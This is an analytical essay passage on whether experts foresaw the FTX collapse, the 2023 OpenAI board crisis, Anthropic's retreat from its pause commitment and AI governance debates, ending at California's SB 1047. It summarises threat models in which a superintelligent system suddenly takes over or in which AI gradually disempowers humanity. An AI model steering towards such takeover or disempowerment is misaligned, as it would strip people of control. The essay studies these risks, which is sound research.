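Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, drew a wider conclusion in *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they could not have been closer to it. He was therefore sceptical that they could predict dangers to far more complex and distant systems. He thought many real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, so he preferred investing in talent and good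 institutions to refining predictions.

Cowen had been fairly close to the fund. Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) carried its launch announcement in March. That month he also published an interview in which he tested how much risk Bankman-Fried would accept, part of which appears in *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox*. Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with the caveat that the two Earths not affect each other, and he defended continuing.

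Each round of the game has a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and otherwise leaves none, so it multiplies the expected number by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and always looks slightly favourable. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840. Eight months before FTX collapsed, Cowen got Sam Bankman-Fried, who controlled the money, to make the alarming admission that he would keep playing. Cowen does not seem to have predicted in public that FTX would fail, so an economist with direct access missed the fraud too.

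Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the movement, doubted that Bankman-Fried's philosophy explained much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 250*, he noted that hundreds of other crypto projects had turned out to be fraudulent without an unusual philosophy behind them. He also thought Bankman-Fried's reasoning was bad. The first dollar given to a cause pays for the best people and the ten-billionth pays for hopeless ones, so doubling a large charitable fortune does much less good than losing it does harm. He added that a gambler who loses everything will be tempted to do something desperate to win it back.

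### Cremer's essay

Carla Zoe Cremer had a better claim than Cowen to have warned people. In May 2022 she said on a podcast that effective altruism had a hunger for power and was blind to it. Three months earlier she had given MacAskill a list of reforms, which she described after the collapse in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). The list included reporting conflicts of interest, rewarding whistleblowers and people who disagreed with the leadership, letting more people decide on grants, and relying less on the movement's own donors. She spent an hour in his office arguing for the reforms and sent a follow-up email, but nobody adopted them.

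Cremer blamed effective altruists for not building institutions "in which they could be wrong safely", rather than for trusting the wrong man. She did not blame longtermism or utilitarianism for the disaster. In her account, the movement had picked people for shared values, and members were too afraid of losing funding or standing to object. She and Luke Kemp had already encountered this fear when they wrote "Democratising Risk". She also described a draft scoring system from 2019 that rated people at conferences partly on IQ and on how far they shared the movement's values. Working on climate change or poverty earned few points, while working on AI or for the movement's own organisations earned the most. The person who started the system told her it had been dropped.

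She had met Bankman-Fried. In 2018 a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the cause, and she agreed to fly to Oxford for a trial with Alameda. She found the team strange and gave up on the job halfway through the day. She was then finishing a biology degree and later began a doctorate in psychology, so the insider who criticized the movement's institutions most clearly was neither an economist nor a political scientist.

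It is less clear that Cremer's reforms would have prevented the losses. She wrote that Enron reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly and evaded the rules anyway. Replying on the Effective Altruism Forum as CarlaZoeC, she described her proposals as standard safeguards meant to reduce risk, not remove it. It seems fair, and modest, to claim that with them more people might have spoken up, declined the money, or known enough to make less ambitious plans with it.

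The most specific written warning came from an outsider. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a pseudonymous essay of 31 August 2022, observed that any legal or ethical scandal around Bankman-Fried would damage the whole movement, which therefore had an incentive to protect his reputation and discourage internal criticism. The essay won no prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, although one panellist singled it out as important. The author did not say a scandal was likely, and the pseudonym hides what they had studied.

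Some of the movement's misjudgements were political. Bankman-Fried's money supported Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Oxford institute, in a 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon, which Flynn lost by a wide margin. Three weeks before FTX's collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described how $11 million from a committee Bankman-Fried had set up gave Flynn a reputation among some locals as "Mr. Creepy Funds".

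### "Professional investors missed it too"

Defenders of the movement usually argue that people whose job was to check also missed the fraud. FTX had raised about $2 billion, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. Alexander wrote that investigative reporters, Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission had been fooled too, and that anybody who could reliably do better than all of them should go into finance.

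The programmer Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, accepted part of this defence but thought it excused the movement too readily. In *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022), he pointed out that Sequoia makes many risky investments and expects some to fail, so it can't spend long examining each one. The movement depended on FTX for far more of its income and had also put its reputation behind the company. An investor can lose only the money invested, but damage to its reputation can leave a movement worse off than if it had never been involved. The movement could also have hired professional investigators, but no single organisation was responsible for doing so.

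Forecasting didn't help either. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 1 percent chance that FTX would default on customers' funds within the year, according to *How could we have avoided this*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One effective altruist had privately put the annual risk at 10 percent in November 2021, but cut it to 5 percent the following March, partly because Sequoia's investment and an audit had reassured him. He was thinking of hacking and trading losses, not fraud.

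A participant in the same discussion argued that few people had thought misconduct at FTX worth discussing, so hardly anyone had tried to estimate its probability, and that this was a bigger problem than the poor estimates. Another replied that singling out FTX was hindsight, because a movement faces many threats that each have a 1 percent chance of happening and cannot assign a person to each.

Both points can be right. If 50 independent threats each have a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Investigating all 50 would be expensive, but a general safeguard, such as independent audits of large donors or a limit on how much any charity takes from one person, protects against many of them at once without anyone predicting which will occur. That is the best argument for Cremer's emphasis on institutions over prediction.

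The value of vetting also depended on how likely a collapse seemed beforehand. One commenter thought $10 million spent on investigations would have been worthwhile even if they had caught only this case. With $1 billion in future grants at stake and a 1 percent chance of collapse, the expected loss was $10 million, so a $10 million investigation would have broken even only if it was certain to succeed. At a 10 percent chance, the expected loss was $100 million and the case for investigating was strong.

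Lawyers and regulators came closer than forecasters to describing the weakness that destroyed FTX. In an April 2022 speech, Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, warned that crypto exchanges held customers' assets while also trading against those customers, functions that traditional markets keep separate. Months before FTX collapsed, the law professor Adam Levitin published a draft paper arguing that customers of a bankrupt exchange might be treated as unsecured creditors. Neither predicted that FTX would fail, but both described what disaster researchers call vulnerability. A lawyer at the Future Fund might at least have asked who was holding FTX customers' deposits.

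Sociologists also had a general account of such crimes. Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers and concluded in 1953 that people in positions of trust steal when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, an opportunity to solve it in secret, and a way to justify the theft to themselves. Alameda's lack of controls provided the opportunity, and a charitable mission may have provided the justification. The financial problem fits the case less well, since prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, before Alameda's heaviest losses. Cressey's conditions are also present at many firms where no one steals.

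### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's directors did act on their doubts about a leader, but the outcome was hardly better for them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Because this required far more money than donors would give, it created a company under the nonprofit in 2019 and sold stakes in it. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

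OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. It could hire and fire the chief executive, and its legal duty was to the mission, not to shareholders. Most directors had to be independent, with no stake in the company. OpenAI advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

Effective altruists had helped to fill those seats. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. Helen Toner, who became a director in 2021, had studied chemical engineering and then security studies. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at a Georgetown University research centre on technology policy. Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Will Hurd, a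 former congressman, left the board in 2023 to run for president. His departure and two others that year reduced the board from nine members to six.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Toner, McCauley, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

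Over the weekend investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back, but it appointed another interim chief executive instead. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

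The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board had explained almost nothing. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft already had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it, so if the staff moved there, the board would be left in charge of very little.

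The directors had the legal power to accept that outcome. *The New York Times* reported that, when OpenAI's leadership warned that the company might be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. But destroying the company would have moved its people and research into a business with no such mission. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it later gave up.

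### What the directors and the lawyers said

Toner gave her side on a podcast in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and, in some cases, lying to it. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had tried to remove her from the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

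The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

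The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive for good reasons without any single incident that obliges them to act. The most important finding for a test of foresight is that the directors did not expect the reaction. Sutskever largely confirmed this in lawsuit testimony that became public in late 2025. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

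Toner and McCauley changed their minds about the structure itself. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for governments to regulate AI companies.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had described the board's problem long before 2023. In a 1997 paper, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, so if a manager knows which projects are good and the owner does not, the owner usually approves whatever the manager suggests. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority, but by Toner's account Altman controlled much of what they knew.

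Organisational theorists would have looked at resources. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations come to respond to whoever supplies what they cannot do without. OpenAI could not do without Microsoft's computers or several hundred skilled employees, and it could lose both. Either theory would have been a reason to ask, before the dismissal, how staff and Microsoft would react.

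But a specialist could have found reasons to expect the structure to hold. Foundations have controlled large Danish companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for decades, and the economist Steen Thomsen has found that such companies tend to last. Those companies pay for much of their growth from their own profits, though, while OpenAI needed billions of dollars from outsiders. Economists, lawyers and sociologists had good questions to ask about the structure, but the answers seem obvious only in hindsight, and none of these specialists seems to have published a forecast that OpenAI's board would lose such a contest.

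The closest thing to a dated prediction is a 2017 argument about the long run by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They described an "amoral drift", in which companies with social aims move towards maximising profit because buyers can make money by taking them over and dropping those aims. OpenAI's later history fits this reasonably well, although investors changed the company without taking it over.

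### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control. Critics petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI was headquartered and incorporated. Hart and another Nobel-winning economist, Joseph Stiglitz, signed one of the petition letters, alongside law professors and former employees. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

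OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, a safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions.

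On paper, the nonprofit kept the power that its board had used in 2023. But the same people sat on almost every seat of both boards, and staff and investors now had ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The foundation's directors have as much reason as their predecessors to fear using that power. The difference was that two attorneys general, who could go to court, were now watching. In a few months they had already made the company give up a plan its investors wanted, which the board could not do in 2023. Lawyers who specialise in charities would have been least surprised by that, because supervising charitable assets is an old duty of American attorneys general.

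### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company had close ties to effective altruism, and FTX had invested $500 million in it. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to bind itself by publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous ability for its models and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre that began inside the Oxford institute, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which called for the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

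Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with a third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It no longer includes the full unilateral commitment to pause. What remains is in an appendix on competitors and applies mainly when Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals.

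The company gave competition as its main reason. Its statement, reported by Firstpost, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the old policy had amounted to tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The board member was referring to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens but could not free himself to steer towards them.

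Readers of the earlier versions could have foreseen this. The October 2024 policy already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. A promise that a company can rewrite by itself is a clear case of a problem economists already knew. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, and that people who expect this will not believe the announcement.

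Researchers in the field had also foreseen this pressure. In 2013 Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Oxford institute, published a model of an AI race. Each team has some ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

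In the example below, company A has an ability of 0.6 and company B has 0.5.

| Step | A's care | A's score | B's care | B's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full care | 1.00 | −0.40 | 1.00 | −0.50 | A | 0% |
| B cuts corners | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.80 | −0.30 | B | 20% |
| A responds | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.80 | −0.30 | A | 15% |
| B responds | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.70 | −0.20 | B | 30% |
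| A responds | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.20 | A | 25% |

Every time A relaxes its standards, it makes the world safer than it would be if B won. This is essentially Anthropic's argument, and it is correct within the model. But the race begins with no chance of disaster and ends with a 25 percent chance. Neither company can prevent this alone, though a law that binds both could.

A 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked at or advised OpenAI at the time, made a similar case in words. It argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and suggested ways to cooperate. Askell is a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, and Hadfield is a law professor with a doctorate in economics. In this case the field's philosophers and mathematicians understood the economics well, some with a specialist's help, but Anthropic's leaders,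 several of them physicists, still made the promise.

The promise lasted two and a half years, but it may still have been worth making. According to GovAI's analysis, policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the promise may have helped produce rules that a company cannot drop. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026.

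Some press coverage was critical. PC Gamer treated the pause as Anthropic's defining promise and wrote that the company had ditched it. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without regulation.

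## What AI governance researchers study, and how they were trained

The 2013 model of an AI race was an early piece of AI governance, meaning research and advocacy on the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI. The main organiser of this work was Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who had argued in 2015 that military and economic competition selects for some technologies over others. His background may have helped the field avoid the blind spots of the philosophers and technologists at Bostrom's Oxford institute, where it began.

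### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at the Oxford institute. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's announcement of a talk at Stanford, said the subject needed "the full body of social science and policy expertise". In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that almost a dozen people at Oxford had recently formed the Center for the Governance of AI, now usually called GovAI.

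In August 2018 the group published its programme, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which named four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make dictatorships very hard to overthrow. A great power might start a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. People might build a superhuman system that did not share human values. Even if the world avoided these three, competition could slowly erode people's values, because anyone who put them ahead of power and wealth would lose ground to rivals who didn't.

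Of the four dangers, only that of a system with the wrong values is mainly technical, and Dafoe thought that a race between companies or countries would make it worse. He described the right institutions as "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with all four. This outlook is very different from the one Cremer and Kemp attributed to the field's founders.

In his research agenda, Dafoe compared AI governance to building a city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone who understands the quarrels between developers and residents, and someone who can draw up a good plan. About 19 pages of the agenda cover the technical part, about 14 cover the politics and about four cover the ideal plan.

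The politics part borrows heavily from economists. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the best product tends to win the whole market, and AI turns more products into software. As machines take over work, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who are fewer and richer than wage earners. Governments might want to tax the winners to help everyone else, but companies could threaten to move abroad, and countries might then compete to offer the lowest taxes. Dafoe also cited research linking exposure to automation with votes for Donald Trump in 2016 and for radical-right parties in Europe. The agenda covered populism, which the 2008 handbook did not, but it appeared two years after Trump's election.

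Some of Dafoe's concerns soon came true. He had warned of "AI nationalism", in which states nurture their own AI companies, and of pressure to stop publishing research once it looked strategically valuable. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld basic details of how it had built its GPT-4 model. Dafoe knew that a trade war had started, but he still counted a "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West among the reasons to hope for an agreement, and that reason held up less well.

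Dafoe also wrote that questions about domestic politics were "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as human-level AI arriving within ten years. That judgement looks doubtful now, since American legislators were fighting over AI bills by 2024. Dafoe was a political scientist who knew the literature on domestic politics well. He explained in his preface that he was writing for people who prioritise extreme stakes, including many effective altruists.

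### The researchers and their funders

Dafoe thanked Bostrom, Ord and several AI researchers for their help, but also the international relations scholars Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager. Baobao Zhang, another contributor, took a doctorate in political science. Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, who both worked in the group, studied international relations at Oxford, and Garfinkel later became GovAI's director. The economist Anton Korinek has led work there on the economics of AI.

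Other organisations have similar leaders. Jason Matheny, who founded the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, has a doctorate in applied economics. The Institute for Law & AI mostly employs lawyers. These are prominent people, and junior staff and visiting fellows may have a different mix of backgrounds, so we can't use these examples to calculate a percentage comparable to the figures for the wider field. Still, AI governance clearly does not fit the description of a field run by moral philosophers.

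In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Open Philanthropy also gave Matheny's centre its founding grant of $55 million. If AI governance researchers share a blind spot, their funders and their focus on extreme risks are more plausible causes than their degrees.

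### Safety and ethics as separate communities

A research group that employs political scientists may still lack contact with some of the people who study AI and society. Much of the social research on AI is done by another community, usually called AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software and the mistreatment of workers.

The two groups quarrelled openly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but many ethics researchers objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the two groups to different academic roots. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Research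 on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue human goals, has roots in control theory and now draws many people whose main concern is extinction.

According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers accuse the alignment community of recruiting from too few educational backgrounds and therefore overlooking society. Ethics researchers also tend to hold developers responsible for what they build, while alignment researchers tend to think that geopolitics and competition leave developers little choice. The alignment researchers' view resembles the determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticize. But Bristow and colleagues consider the picture of two camps a caricature. Both groups want regulation and distrust the companies, and many people belong to neither.

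Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the two fields by looking at who writes with whom. From 102,329 papers at twelve computer science and AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one community. They also traced chains of co-authors, counting two people who haven't written together as two steps apart if both have written with a third. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

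The divide is real, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. With shuffled community labels the share was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide, because a few people are very well connected. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both communities. AI governance researchers also often publish in policy reports and law journals, which the conference data leave out.

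### The accumulative account

Since 2024, three accounts of AI's future have put politics and economics at the centre. One is by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also has a doctorate in mathematics, who tries to join the concerns of the ethics and safety communities. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system suddenly takes over or destroys the world, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock brings it down.

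Kasirzadeh illustrated the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and the American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, a shock that a healthier world might have recovered from. Markets crash, people riot, nobody believes official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

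A simple model shows how this differs from adding up harms. Suppose new disruptions do 2 points of damage every year, society repairs half of the existing damage each year, and it breaks down when damage reaches 8 points. The damage settles at 4, where society repairs 2 points a year and suffers 2 new ones. If distrust and poverty cut the yearly repair rate from a half to a fifth, the damage rises from 4 to 5.2, 6.2, 6.9, 7.5 and, in the fifth year, just over 8. The disruptions are no larger than before, so someone who assessed each one separately would see nothing alarming.

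The strongest objection concerns that rate of repair. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario for including only feedback loops that make things worse. In the past, people who disliked a technology's effects have organised, voted, gone on strike or changed how they used it, and any of these could raise the rate of repair. He therefore calls the scenario technologically deterministic, despite its social subject matter. This criticism is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the path to collapse includes temporary recoveries, but she doesn't explain who brings them about or why they fail.

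Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, and pointed to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows how a shock can spread, but it is a poor example of irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections carried vaccines.

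AI progress since 2024 has made it more plausible that disruptions will arrive faster than institutions can repair the damage. It has also made a sudden catastrophe more plausible, so it does not favour either of Kasirzadeh's two paths over the other. Her account still lacks a way to measure how close a society is to the threshold, and she has proposed simulations as the next step.

### Gradual disempowerment

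Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why people might lose the power to fix what goes wrong. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. People influence them deliberately, as voters and consumers, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. If AI replaces human work and thought, this unintended influence, which may have mattered more than voting, will fade.

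Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, of which 80 billion comes from people's work. A crackdown that drives out skilled workers and cuts this revenue by a quarter costs the government 20 billion. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and human work brings in only 8 billion, the same crackdown costs 2 billion. The government's leaders may be no crueller than before, but they have much less financial reason for restraint. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while an automated force might not refuse. Dafoe had already noted in his 2018 agenda that autonomous weapons could free a dictator from needing the army's consent.

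Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone in this direction. A firm that insists on human managers would lose to one that doesn't, and a state that limits AI would fall behind its rivals. Remedies in one area can also create problems in another. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying every citizen an income, but citizens would then rely on the state for that income, and the state would no longer depend on them.

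In a mild outcome, people might be rich and comfortable but have little say; in a severe one, AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy until many people could not afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the severe outcome as a flowchart that runs from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot pay for basic needs. Most of its remedies concern how society adopts AI and looks after people, because no single system or decision causes the harm.

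The main evidence that states neglect citizens they don't need comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues rely on a 1987 book about such states in the Arab world, but political scientists have argued about the theory ever since. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy once governments took the profits from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions might survive an AI windfall too, though Norway still needed its people for almost everything besides oil.

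Jedlička's objection also applies here, since it would be historically odd for a society to slide into powerlessness without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues asked why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. That is possible, but people would keep their votes and much of their bargaining power in the early stages, when resistance would be most effective. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI replaces human work over decades or within a few years, and recent rapid progress makes the shorter period easier to imagine.

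In late 2026 states and firms still need people, and no rich country has lost its tax base to machines. The evidence for competitive pressure is better, since Anthropic cited it when it dropped most of its promise to pause. But one company's decision does not show that voters or governments will give in to that pressure too.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expected much slower change. By "normal" they meant that people should treat AI as a tool they can shape and control, not as a new species. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term did not imply that AI was unimportant. Their view was partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction, and partly advice.

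The prediction rests on a distinction between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the same argument, gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Narayanan stressed that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. For instance, a model may pass a law exam but be unable to deal with a nervous client or an incomplete file. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption in dangerous or highly regulated work to trail the technology by decades.

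Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in some profession, reliable products exist for half of those tasks, and a quarter of workplaces use the products. AI then does 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of the profession's work. A perfect model that could do every task would raise this only to 12.5 percent, while doubling the number of workplaces that use the products would raise it to 20 percent. Slow adoption also delayed the gains from electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about 40 years to benefit much from it, because they first had to replace central steam engines with many small motors and rearrange their buildings around them.

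In the LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology*, one critic agreed that the effects might be gradual at first but denied that this made AI similar to earlier inventions. We can infer little about where a process ends from its gradual start. Electric motors could not design better motors or advise factory owners on how to install them. If AI can build its own products and help firms reorganise, the second and third numbers in the calculation may start to rise with the first. The companies that develop AI also face few of the barriers that slow down hospitals and courts, so AI could speed up AI research long before most workplaces have changed.

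A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work, thought the label would invite misreading. The reviewer also pointed out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and job losses.

By late 2026 AI's abilities had grown faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics and programming. This has weakened the case for treating superhuman systems as remote, but it does not refute the prediction about adoption, which concerns how fast other people and organisations change. The economy has changed much less than the models have. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right for another twenty years about how slowly hospitals adopt AI and still be wrong about AI laboratories.

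### Where the ideas came from

Most of the ideas in these accounts are old. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to what happened to horses after tractors arrived. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a slow disaster in which "evolutionary development" erodes humanity's potential or core values. In 2017 the economists Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether AI might compete with people for resources until wages no longer covered basic necessities. In 2018 Dafoe listed the erosion of values by competition, but placed it last.

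Technical researchers also noticed social risks early. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* mainly for other AI researchers, and most of it describes 29 technical research directions. But its list of hazardous social conditions includes unsafe races, "economic displacement of humans" and "human enfeeblement". Andrew Critch trained as a mathematician, and David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

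The fuller accounts came late. Kasirzadeh's paper appeared in January 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT and over two decades after Bostrom's brief passage. Social scientists as a group were not much quicker to connect lost jobs with a permanent loss of political control. Economists mostly wrote about wages and inequality, and political scientists about surveillance, weapons and rivalry between states.

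The people who made the connection had mixed training. Jan Kulveit trained as a physicist, and Krueger and David Duvenaud work on machine learning. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, none of whom listed an economics or politics department. But they took much of their material from social scientists, including Charles Tilly's work on how states came to depend on their citizens, and they called for more help from economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists. Narayanan and Kapoor are both computer scientists, although their central idea comes from research on the diffusion of innovations, which the sociologist Everett Rogers made famous in 1962. Jedlička's critique, which draws most directly on sociology, followed in August 2026.

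## American AI law from SB 1047 to the 2026 White House accord

Legislation tests political judgement quickly because a bill becomes law or fails on a known date, whereas it may take decades to learn whether AI will slowly strip people of power. In 2024, people who worried that AI might cause human extinction made their first large attempt to pass an American law, and many of them wrote down their predictions beforehand.

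### The California bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

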